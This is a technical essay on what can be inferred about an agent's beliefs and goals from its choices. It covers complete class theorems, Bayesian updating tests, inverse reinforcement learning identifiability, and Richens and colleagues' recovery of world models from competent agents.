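### Worst-case agents that look like expected-utility maximisers

An agent who judges each act by its worst case would choose C if A, B and C were her only options. But if she can toss a coin between A and B, she will do so, because the toss gives her an expected payoff of 5 in either state. That choice is also optimal for an expected-utility maximiser who thinks the two states are equally likely. More generally, Kuzmics (2017) argues in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that violate expected utility, yet always chooses as if she were maximising it.

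Someone who thinks the three colours in Ellsberg's urn are equally likely is indifferent between betting on red and on black, and between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow, so she may choose as Ellsberg's subjects did. The urn seems to be a counterexample because no prior makes an agent strictly prefer both red to black and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, but an observer who sees only choices can't tell whether the preferences are strict.

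An experimenter could try to exclude this explanation by raising the prize to 101 dollars for the bets on black and on red-or-yellow, and tossing a coin to decide which of the agent's two choices to pay out. If she still picks red and black-or-yellow, she has a half chance of 100 dollars whatever the urn contains. If she picks the other two bets, her chance of winning is the average of the probabilities of black and not-black, which is also a half whatever the urn contains, but the prize is 101 dollars. Ellsberg's choices are now a dominated plan, so no prior makes them optimal. A worst-case agent avoids them if she evaluates the whole plan, but still makes them if she evaluates each choice separately. An observer can therefore distinguish an agent who evaluates each choice separately from an expected-utility maximiser, but not one who evaluates the whole plan.

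Suppose an investor thinks the chance that an asset pays 1 rather than nothing is between 0.3 and 0.6, and judges trades by their worst case. If she knows the price, she buys below 0.3, sells above 0.6 and does nothing in between. No expected-utility maximiser would stay out of the market over such a wide range of prices. But *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) shows that if investors must submit limit orders, which fix in advance the prices at which they will trade, an observer can't distinguish such an investor from one who maximises expected utility.

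### Finer descriptions of the world

The theorem rules out fewer policies as we describe the states in more detail. Suppose a forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it rains. An agent gets 1 if it carries an umbrella in the rain or leaves it at home in dry weather, and 0 otherwise. Its four policies have these expected utilities:

| Policy | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 0.8 | 0.8 |
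| Always carry the umbrella | 1 | 0 |
| Never carry it | 0 | 1 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Following the forecast dominates doing the opposite, so no prior over rain and dry weather can rationalise the agent who does the opposite.

This conclusion depends on the agent accepting that the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time. Demski thinks that an argument for using probabilities shouldn't assume that the agent already has some, so he treats observation errors as part of the world. In our example, that means replacing the two states with four pairs, such as "it rains and the forecast says dry". Doing the opposite of the forecast is now admissible, because it gets the maximum of 1 in both pairs where the forecast is wrong. It is optimal for a prior that puts all its weight on those pairs, so the agent may believe that the forecast is always wrong.

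We can rationalise a very wide range of policies this way. For each observation, we find a world in which the agent's response is optimal, and we suppose that the agent expects to be in that world whenever it makes that observation. The agent's response to one observation then doesn't restrict its responses to others. The theorem still excludes responses such as C, which aren't optimal under any belief.

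Even that restriction disappears if the worlds can contain unusual rewards. Given any policy, suppose the agent believes that the world will end after $N$ steps with probability $2^{-N}$, and that when it ends, the agent will get a huge reward if its last action was the one the policy prescribes. At every step it thinks there is an even chance that this step is the last, so it always follows the policy. Its utility function can be ordinary, because the behaviour comes from the prior.

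### Updating on unknown evidence

One might hope to do better by observing beliefs directly. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, imagines an analyst who knows what a large group of identical agents believe before and after each receives a signal, but not what the agents think about the signals. He proves that their beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if there is some constant $c$ such that

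$$\bar\mu_1(E)\le c\,\mu_0(E)\quad\text{for every event }E,$$

where $\mu_0$ is their prior and $\bar\mu_1$ is the average of their later beliefs. With finitely many states, this means only that agents can't come to believe something to which they initially gave zero probability. If the prior gives every state positive probability, any later beliefs will do.

Suppose everyone starts by giving rain a probability of 0.5. After the signals, half of them give it 0.7 and the other half 0.9. They could all have followed Bayes' rule, even though every signal they received raised the probability. They may have expected each of these two signals with probability 0.3125, and a third signal that would have ruled out rain, but never arrived, with probability 0.375. The average of 0.9, 0.7 and 0, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.5, the probability they started with.

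To get a useful test, the analyst has to restrict what the agents may believe about the signals. Molavi compares his own condition with two stricter ones from earlier work. Here they are for a prior of 0.5:

| What the agents believe about the signals | Condition | Half at 0.4, half at 0.9 | Half at 0.7, half at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that allows for the signals they get | None | Consistent | Consistent |
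| Only signals that really occur are possible | The prior lies between the later beliefs | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The true frequency of each signal | The later beliefs average 0.5 | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

The condition in the middle row comes from *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016), which studies what laboratory subjects might believe about the experiment itself. Shmaya and Yariv found that if these beliefs are unrestricted, "anything goes", meaning that Bayes' rule can fit any behaviour, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. But if subjects receive their information during the experiment, an analyst can plausibly restrict what they believe about its source, and Bayes' rule has testable consequences again. For example, a subject who watches the experimenter draw balls from a transparent jar can hardly have expected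 a colour that isn't in it.

### Utility over whole histories

The observer has even more freedom if she doesn't know the agent's utilities. As we saw at the start, she can rationalise a single action by assigning utility 1 to it and 0 to everything else. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) extends this to a complete policy. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, and set

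$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the policy takes action }a\text{ after }h,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy earns the maximum of 1 at every step, so it is optimal whatever the agent believes. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both count as expected-utility maximisers, although neither seems to have a goal.

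Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't exclude these agents, because most of its axioms concern lotteries. If the observer sees only which history the agent brings about in a world without chance, she can suppose that the agent ranks that history first, so the axioms rule out no behaviour. They rule out more if outcomes are states of the world at a particular time. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for the apple. If she cares only about the fruit and money she ends up with, she would have done better to keep the apple. But if her utility can depend on the whole history, she may have enjoyed the trading. Shah argues that utility functions over momentary states can't capture everything people care about, so we have no reason to assume that an AI system must have one.

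The observer may also describe the outcomes wrongly. Suppose a shopper wants fruit that will keep for a week. She trades overripe pears for apples, and a few minutes later trades the apples that are overripe for fresher pears. Her choices are consistent if we classify fruit by how long it will last. An observer who classifies it by type will conclude that she can't make up her mind, and that a clever trader could take all her money. An observer who doesn't know what her utility function ranges over can't establish whether she is rational.

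### Simple beliefs and simple goals

One response is to accept that expected utility excludes no policy, but require the agent's beliefs and utilities to be simple. People often predict each other's behaviour this way. If we know someone wants to catch a train and believes it leaves at nine, we can predict what she will do when her usual road is closed, even if we have never seen her face that problem.

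To test the idea, we can measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the number of bits needed to write it down. Suppose a robot moves around a grid of 100 squares, with four possible moves in each. Listing its move in every square takes 200 bits. Naming a destination square takes about 7 bits, plus a fixed number for the instruction to go there by the shortest route, along the row and then the column. If we have seen the robot move in 30 squares, always towards one corner by this route, the list leaves its moves in the other 70 open, while the destination hypothesis predicts them all. An observer who halves her confidence in a hypothesis for every extra bit will prefer the destination. She will also reject Shah's utility function for this robot if it only records the list, since it then takes at least as many bits as the list.

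So a preference for simplicity does restore predictions, but it leaves several problems:

- It doesn't show that the agent has a goal. "The robot twitches" and "the robot values twitching" are both short, and they make the same predictions.
- Simple hypotheses can compete with each other. Suppose the robot's charger is in the corner that it always heads for. It may want to reach the charger or the corner. If we move the charger and the robot still goes to the corner, it may value the corner, or it may believe the charger is still there.
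- The order of simplicity depends on the language. A hypothesis about chargers is short only if the language has a word for them.
- Some behaviour is simpler to describe as a rule. "She keeps her promises" is short, but a utility function over states of the world that produces the same behaviour may be very long.

In the bet on rain from the opening section, linear utility with a probability of 0.65 and square-root utility with a probability of 0.80 take about equally long to write down, so simplicity hardly helps us choose between them either. Theorists of inverse reinforcement learning have proved that simplicity also doesn't separate an agent's goals from its irrationality.

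The arguments for expected utility also don't imply that an agent's goals are simple. Support for that claim has to come from evidence about how people or machines work. Shah argues that if a system contains an explicit utility function, the function must be short enough to write down, and he expects a system that maximises a simple function to behave as though it has goals. This argument doesn't apply to a system that contains no such function, even if we can describe it as maximising one.

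### Whether the fitted prior is a belief

A simple prior that makes all of an agent's choices optimal may not describe what the agent believes. A reader of Demski's essay objected that such a prior is only a rationalisation, because the agent may have reached its choices in some other way, and Demski largely agreed. Nehring (2016) similarly takes the official purpose of representation theorems in general to be compact redescription of behaviour rather than explanation.

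In the reader's example, Nash bargaining, two people choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Their choice is always efficient, so it maximises some weighted sum of the gains, but they never used those weights. We can make this an example about beliefs by replacing the two people with two states. Suppose an agent chooses payoffs $x$ in state 1 and $y$ in state 2 to maximise $xy$. When its options satisfy $x+2y=12$, it chooses 6 and 3. If the payoffs are utilities, this choice maximises expected utility only if state 1 has probability 1/3. When its options satisfy $2x+y=12$, it chooses 3 and 6, and the fitted probability is 2/3. The agent followed the same rule both times, so the change in the fitted prior reflects the change in its options, not what it expects.

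People who take belief to be whatever best explains behaviour have a good answer to this. Maximising $xy$ is the same as maximising $\log x+\log y$, so if the payoffs are sums of money, an agent with logarithmic utility who thinks the two states equally likely will make both choices. We can use this to predict its choices from other menus. On this view, we fitted the wrong prior because we looked at one menu at a time and assumed the wrong utility scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes on decision theory similarly defend inferring a person's real attitudes from the fit of a representation.

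Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007) argue in *Rationality of Belief* that a rational agent need not behave as if she had a single prior. They therefore reject the claim that rational behaviour implicitly defines an agent's beliefs even if she isn't aware of them. They also argue that consistent beliefs can be irrational. In their example, a graduate student is certain that he is one of the world's best economists. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors can't recognise his talent. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms and update by Bayes' rule, yet we would call him delusional. The example implies that an observer shouldn't reject a fitted prior merely because it is absurd. It doesn't count against inferring beliefs from behaviour, since the student really does believe in his own genius.

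*Rationality of Belief* also gives an example with two coins. You have tossed one of them 1,000 times and got 500 heads, and you know nothing about the other. You would probably give heads a probability of 50 per cent for each, but for very different reasons. A prior over each coin's bias can express this difference, though Gilboa and colleagues object that the Bayesian approach can't. Their objection holds only if the prior covers just the next toss. Suppose you initially treated every bias as equally likely, and each coin now lands heads three times in a row. Your probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.80 for the unknown coin but stays near 0.50 for the familiar one. So to interpret a fitted prior, an observer should watch how the agent responds to evidence as well as how it bets.

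### Imprecise beliefs and precise behaviour

The dispute matters most to people who think that our beliefs should often be imprecise. Gilboa and colleagues argue that we know too much about an event such as a war to treat war and peace symmetrically, and too little to justify any particular probability. An agent might therefore hold a set of priors, rule out the plans that are worse than some alternative under every prior in the set, and pick one of the rest. If she also avoids dominated plans, the complete class theorem implies that some precise prior fits her behaviour. Defenders of imprecise beliefs reply that this prior is only a mathematical device. The theorem doesn't determine which prior she should use, or imply that she should use one to make decisions.

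Critics have tried to show that the fitted prior must belong to her set. Suppose there is some chance that someone will offer her bets on any question, with payoffs like those in the forecasting example. To avoid a dominated plan, she must decide in advance what odds she would report, and those odds must match the prior if it is to fit her behaviour. Her rule permits only odds within her set, so the fitted prior must lie there too. Even if this is right, it doesn't make the fitted prior her belief. Someone whose set runs from 0.3 to 0.6 may report 0.5 only because she had to report something, when 0.4 would have been just as acceptable to her.

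Critics also argue that imprecise beliefs either harm an agent or make no difference to her behaviour. If she decides one step at a time, she can end up with a dominated plan, like the agent who turned down the 101-dollar prizes. If she avoids this by checking each step against an overall plan, she behaves exactly like someone with a precise prior and differs only psychologically. Critics add that if her set of priors is wide, almost every action is permissible, so the rule gives her little guidance. Defenders accept that this can happen, but think she shouldn't invent precise beliefs to get clearer advice. They would rather narrow down the permissible plans with further principles, such as minimising her worst-case regret.

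If the critics' argument is right, and an agent has already planned how she would respond to every bet and every piece of evidence she might encounter, an observer can't tell from the choices covered by that plan whether she started with a set of priors or a single prior. The observer would have to find out how she made the plan.

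## Inferring goals from a policy when the environment is known

An observer who may attribute any prior to an agent can explain almost any policy. She can do better if the agent knows how its environment works, because she can then learn its beliefs by studying the environment herself. That leaves only the goal to infer. (Richens and colleagues solve the converse problem, where the observer knows the goal and wants the workings of the environment.)

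Computer scientists call inferring a goal from a policy inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed in 2000, starts from the policy and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. Economists independently developed a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Copying the travellers' habits would be enough to predict more trips on the same roads, but knowing what they want also helps to predict what they will do when a road closes.

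The standard model is a Markov decision process. Here a state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as the square a robot is standing on, rather than a way the whole world might turn out. In state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The agent discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$ for each step it has to wait, and maximises the expected value of

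$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The observer knows $P$ and $\gamma$, sees the whole policy, and wants to infer the reward function $R$. If the agent plans perfectly, each action it takes must have at least as high a value as any other action available in that state, which gives the observer linear inequalities in $R$. Usually many reward functions satisfy all of them.

### What a perfect planner leaves open

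A constant reward function fits any policy, because it makes every policy optimal. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) therefore require a method to be correct only for agents whose reward function is not constant. They also ignore differences in scale and zero point, which don't matter for rewards, just as they don't for utilities.

Shaping is harder to dismiss. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. It is as if the agent paid back a deposit on leaving each state and collected a new one on entering the next. Over a whole run the deposits cancel, except for the first:

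$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't affect where it starts, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goals than one that doesn't. Many models assume that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking the action and then following its usual policy, and the "temperature" $\tau$ measures how random its choices are. The frequencies of its actions then show how much better one action is than another, not only which is best. But they still don't determine the shaping terms. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy gives only three independent frequencies per state, or 30 in all. The ten missing numbers are the values of $\Phi$. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation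 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a policy determines the reward up to shaping and changes that leave the average reward for each action the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that more data from the same environment can't help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to infinitely many states, where rewards for things that never happen under the agent's policy are also undetermined.

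Economists often get a unique answer by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, for instance that doing nothing is worth zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses such a normalisation to choose among the rewards that fit. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption does not make the fit worse. At a temperature of 1, for example, we can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of its observed probability. This reward fits the policy perfectly but may have nothing to do with what the agent wants.

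### Three rooms and two buttons

A robot starts in a hall with a red button and a blue button. Red sends it to a charging room and blue to a storeroom, and it stays in whichever room it enters. Its discount factor is 1/2. We see it press red. It may want to be in the charging room, or it may simply like pressing the red button:

| | Likes the charging room | Likes the red button |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for pressing red | 0 | 1 |
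| Reward for each step in the charging room | 1 | 0 |
| All other rewards | 0 | 0 |
| **Original wiring:** value of red | 1 | 1 |
| Value of blue | 0 | 0 |
| **Swapped wiring:** value of red | 0 | 1 |
| Value of blue | 1 | 0 |

In the original wiring, the two reward functions differ only by shaping. Let $\Phi$ be 2 in the charging room and 0 elsewhere. Shaping changes the reward for a step in the charging room from 1 to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the reward for pressing red from 0 to 1. Both robots press red, and if they choose randomly with a temperature of 1, each presses it 73 per cent of the time. But if an electrician swaps the wires, the robot that likes the charging room switches to blue, while the other still presses red.

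This does not contradict the proof that shaping never matters, because the deposits cancel in any environment as long as we attach them to the states the robot actually enters. A robot with a bonus of 1 for *entering the charging room* would also switch to blue. But in the original wiring, entering the charging room and pressing red always go together, so the observer can credit the bonus to the button instead. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that may depend on the state that follows an action. They prove that for any true reward function, there is another that fits the old environment equally well and assigns whatever average rewards we like to every action whose effects have changed. The ambiguity is harmless if we only want to know what the robot should do in the old environment.

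### Watching the agent in several environments

We can learn more by watching the robot under both wirings. Let $x$ be how much more it likes pressing red than blue, and $y$ how much more the charging room is worth to it than the storeroom. Pressing red is worth $x+y$ more than pressing blue in the original wiring, and $x-y$ more after the swap. If a perfect planner presses red and then blue, $y$ is larger than $|x|$, so the robot cares more about the room than the button. If instead the robot presses red 73 per cent of the time before the swap and 27 per cent after, at a temperature of 1, the differences are about 1 and −1, so $x$ is about 0 and $y$ is about 1.

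According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two environments are typically enough for agents that choose randomly in this way, as long as their actions have sufficiently varied effects. Each environment alone leaves one free number per state, but the same reward function has to fit both, and together these conditions usually leave only a constant free. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the more the two environments differ, the better the inferred reward carries over to a third.

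Amin and Singh give the example of a perfect planner that always takes the shortest path to a square $x$ in a maze. It may also like another square, $y$, and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. An experimenter can test this by moving the walls. Suppose $x$ is then 11 steps away and $y$ only 4, and the agent goes to $y$ and stays there. If its discount factor is 0.8 and no other square is worth anything, $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^7$, or 21 per cent, as much as $x$.

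An experimenter who could make any action lead to any state would need few environments to infer an agent's utilities. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between pairs of states. Then, in every other state, it offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble on the best and worst states. Each choice halves the range of possible values for that state. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility, applied to all the states at once. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of one part in a thousand, about 30 environments suffice. Moving the walls of a maze gives the experimenter less control, but it still works better than using a single maze. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where the best square was worth 10, the best single-maze method they tried misjudged the value of at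 least one square by more than 5.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations needed by letting the observer choose which environments to watch the agent in. The method goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to reach the same quality. Its guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows, and that the agent is optimal apart from randomness at a known temperature. If the agent falls short of this, the result contains an extra error proportional to the shortfall.

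All these methods also assume that the agent understands each new environment. If the robot presses the red button after the wires are swapped, it may like the button, or it may not know about the swap.

### Attitudes to risk

So far the agent has maximised its expected total reward, which makes it indifferent to risk. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead gives the agent a utility function $U$ for the total, so that it maximises the expected value of $U(\sum_t R_t)$. In the paper's example, someone can take 50 euros or a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. Many people would take the 50 if they had earned nothing so far, but would gamble if they already had 1,000. The right choice depends on what the agent has already earned as well as its current state, so an observer who records only the current state might mistake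 a consistent attitude to risk for random error.

Knowing an agent's reward function $R$ isn't enough to identify its attitude to risk. If somebody with no money takes 50 euros over a fair coin toss for 150 euros or nothing, and $U(0)$ is 0, the choice shows only that $U(50)$ is at least half of $U(150)$. Lazzati and Metelli prove that utility functions which fit the same behaviour can predict different choices in a new environment, and that watching the agent in several environments helps. But an environment without chance reveals nothing about $U$, because the agent picks the largest total whatever its attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli leave open the harder problem of inferring $R$ and $U$ together.

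An agent may also be unsure of its own goal. Suppose one donor cares equally about poverty and animal welfare, while another thinks only one of them matters but is unsure which, and gives each a probability of one half. If both maximise the same weighted sum, they make the same donations until the second donor hears an argument that changes her mind. A friend who has already heard that argument should advise the two donors differently, but can't tell them apart from their past behaviour.

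### Agents that may plan badly

People forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge probabilities. To allow for this, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees the policy and has to split it into these two parts.

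Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits. Here are four ways to split the policy of the robot that presses whichever button leads to the charging room:

- It likes the charging room, and its planner maximises reward.
- It hates the charging room, and its planner minimises reward.
- Its planner ignores reward and produces this policy whatever the robot likes.
- It gets a reward for each action that the policy prescribes, and its planner takes the best immediate reward.

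The last of these is Shah's utility function from the previous section. Moving the robot to new environments doesn't help, because in every environment a planner that minimises the opposite of $R$ behaves exactly like one that maximises $R$. Someone who only wants to predict the robot can ignore the difference, but someone who wants to help it needs to know whether its utility function is $R$ or the opposite.

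The sensible explanation need not be the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Any such program needs only a short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, to produce the policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Given the policy, another short instruction produces the planner that ignores reward. That explanation is therefore within a few instructions of the simplest possible one, and so is the explanation that rewards each prescribed action. The planner that minimises $-R$ needs only two more minus signs than the one that maximises $R$.

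They also argue, without claiming a proof, that a sensible account of a human being is considerably longer than these, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include such details. This is disputable, since a program for the policy has to reproduce the same quirks. The argument from minus signs is more secure, because it works however long the sensible account is, but what counts as simple still depends on the language. We could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol, but only if we already knew that account.

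Simplicity can still help us work out which policy an agent is probably following, as it did for the earlier robot on a grid, but it doesn't divide that policy into a goal and a way of pursuing it.

### A hand of poker

The same ambiguity can arise between people who plan perfectly well, not just with a planner as absurd-sounding as one that minimises reward. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of poker. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds the two cards that give him a straight flush. Bob has just raised, and she can either call or fold.

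Say the pot is 100 dollars and calling costs 50. If Alice thinks she has the better hand with probability $q$, she expects to gain $100q-50(1-q)$ dollars by calling, which is positive when $q$ is above 1/3. But she may care more about Bob than the money, and hope that winning will put him in a good mood. Then she wants to lose as much as she can, so she calls only when $q$ is below 1/3.

| | Thinks Bob is probably bluffing | Thinks Bob probably has the straight flush |
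|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

If Alice calls, we can rule out two of the four combinations of goal and belief, but we learn nothing about either one separately. Seeing Bob's cards ourselves wouldn't help, because her choice depends on what she thinks they are.

We could look at how she played earlier in the evening. But if she wants to charm Bob, she may have played to win until now, so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. We could ask her, but people have good reasons to lie about both poker strategy and attraction. Letting her raise as well would give us more evidence, but it would also add new possible motives, such as frightening Bob into folding.

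We could still discover Alice's goal by showing her Bob's cards, or by watching her play on a night when he stays at home. But the observer needs some independent information about her beliefs, because her bets alone don't provide it. An observer who knows an agent's goal can also infer its beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite research from 2025 that inferred what professional tennis players believe about where to serve, on the reasonable assumption that they want to win the game.

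### Assumptions that separate goals from mistakes

One reply is to model particular human failings. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider people with false beliefs and people who discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of an outcome $d$ days away by, say, $1+d$. Such a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, since the 110 counts as only 55. She also prefers 110 dollars in 31 days (which counts as 3.44) to 100 in 30 days (3.23), but when the thirtieth day comes, she will prefer the 100.

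In their main example, someone walks through a small town looking for lunch. She sets off towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A good planner would be unlikely to take that route, whichever place she preferred, but someone who didn't foresee the temptation might. Over three trips she eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once. If we use a model without temptation, we infer that she prefers the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and the figure rises if we assume beforehand that large random errors are unlikely. Another walker takes a long detour around the doughnut shop. He may be avoiding temptation, or heading for a noodle shop that he doesn't know is closed.

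When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of such walks, people rated temptation highest. Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's inferences resemble people's. The ratings can't show that either the model or the people are right about the walker, who is imaginary. A model of biases also has to be accurate, because Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the assumed link between goals and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

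Another approach infers beliefs and rewards jointly. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes, whose colours give unreliable hints about what is inside. Food appeared in the first box with a probability of 0.15 per step, but the animal thought it was 0.20, and it was wrong about the other rates too. They used its actions and the colours it saw to recover its mistaken beliefs and how much it disliked travelling and opening boxes. They had to assume that the animal knew how the task worked except for the numbers, and that it acted rationally on its beliefs, with some randomness. They also fixed the value of food at 1, which ruled out an animal that wanted to avoid food, like an Alice who wants to lose.

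In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) infer rewards without a model of the planner. They train a program on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards the agents were pursuing. The program learns to infer the rewards from the behaviour, even when the agents plan badly or only gesture at what they want. With enough data, the method does as well as any method could. But it needs training examples from agents whose goals we already know, and new people must behave like the agents in those examples.

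Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that every successful method needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake and can't be learned from observing behaviour. They infer that people must share many of these assumptions, since we judge each other's goals and often agree. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's choices, the respondents disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An observer who wants to correct for someone's mistakes has to decide whose view of a mistake to use, and the person's own view may change from day to day.

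## Inferring beliefs about the world from competence at tasks

An observer who sets an agent's goal doesn't have to infer it. If a robot reliably does what we tell it, the method it chooses reveals what it expects each method to achieve. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this idea precise by proving that if an agent does well enough at many multi-step goals, an observer can calculate from the agent's policy how its environment works.

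One example is a maintenance robot told to repair a broken machine or alert an engineer. If it goes looking for the engineer, it presumably thinks it is less likely to succeed at the repair than at alerting them. A single choice like this shows only which of two probabilities the robot thinks is higher, but a well-designed series of choices can give a numerical estimate of a probability.

### Either-or goals

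The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent always sees the current state and never acts at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and each sub-goal is something that has to happen now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also consist of several such sequences, and the agent picks which one to complete. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

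The agent has to satisfy a regret bound. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.04 and the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent has to achieve it at least 48 per cent of the time.

Suppose we want to know how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. We tell the robot to push the door ten times, coming back after each push, and to do one of two things:

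- raise its left arm first, and then get the door open at most $k$ times, or
- raise its right arm first, and then get the door open more than $k$ times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so all it can do is commit itself to the likelier result. If each push works with probability 0.7, these are its chances:

| $k$ | Left arm: at most $k$ openings | Right arm: more than $k$ openings |
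|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

As we raise $k$, a perfect robot switches from the right arm to the left at 7, the median number of openings. If we see it switch there, we can infer that the door opens with probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range.

We get a less precise estimate from a less capable robot. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the robot may choose a result that is only half as likely as the alternative. It could then raise either arm when $k$ is 6 or 7, but it must still raise the correct arm when $k$ is 5 or 8. So it switches at 6, 7 or 8, and we estimate the probability at 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

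We can recover all the transition probabilities by asking similar questions about every action in every state. The proof uses only about $n$ goals for each transition, so the robot doesn't need to be good at every possible goal.

### The size of the error

Write $P$ for the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ for the observer's estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

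Each push of the door takes two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing it and one for the result. Raising an arm takes one more, so a maximum depth of 50 allows 24 pushes. If $P$ is 0.5, $n$ is 50 and $\delta$ is 0.04, the limit on the error is about 0.10, so the estimate must lie between 0.40 and 0.60. Halving this limit requires goals about four times as deep.

Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with a $\delta$ of 0.9 need only succeed a tenth as often as the best policy, yet its error is at most 0.32 at a depth of 50 and 0.03 at a depth of 5,000. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For an event that happens one time in a hundred, a depth of 50 and a $\delta$ of 0.04 allow an error as large as 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the regret bound without knowing that a rare accident is possible.

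### Goals one step away

Now suppose we only give an agent goals for the next step. We tell the robot with the red and blue buttons to be in the charging room one step from now, and it presses red. If it is perfect at such goals, red must be at least as likely as blue to lead to the charging room. But the probabilities could be 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue, or 0.02 and 0.01.

Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is perfect at every goal of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. They consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so any policy we observe is compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1.

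Repeated tries avoid this problem, much as finely divided states do in Savage's theorem. Ten pushes can produce anywhere from zero to ten openings, and we can ask the robot to compare different groups of these results.

### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible results. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, and retrained the agent ten times for each length on different walks.

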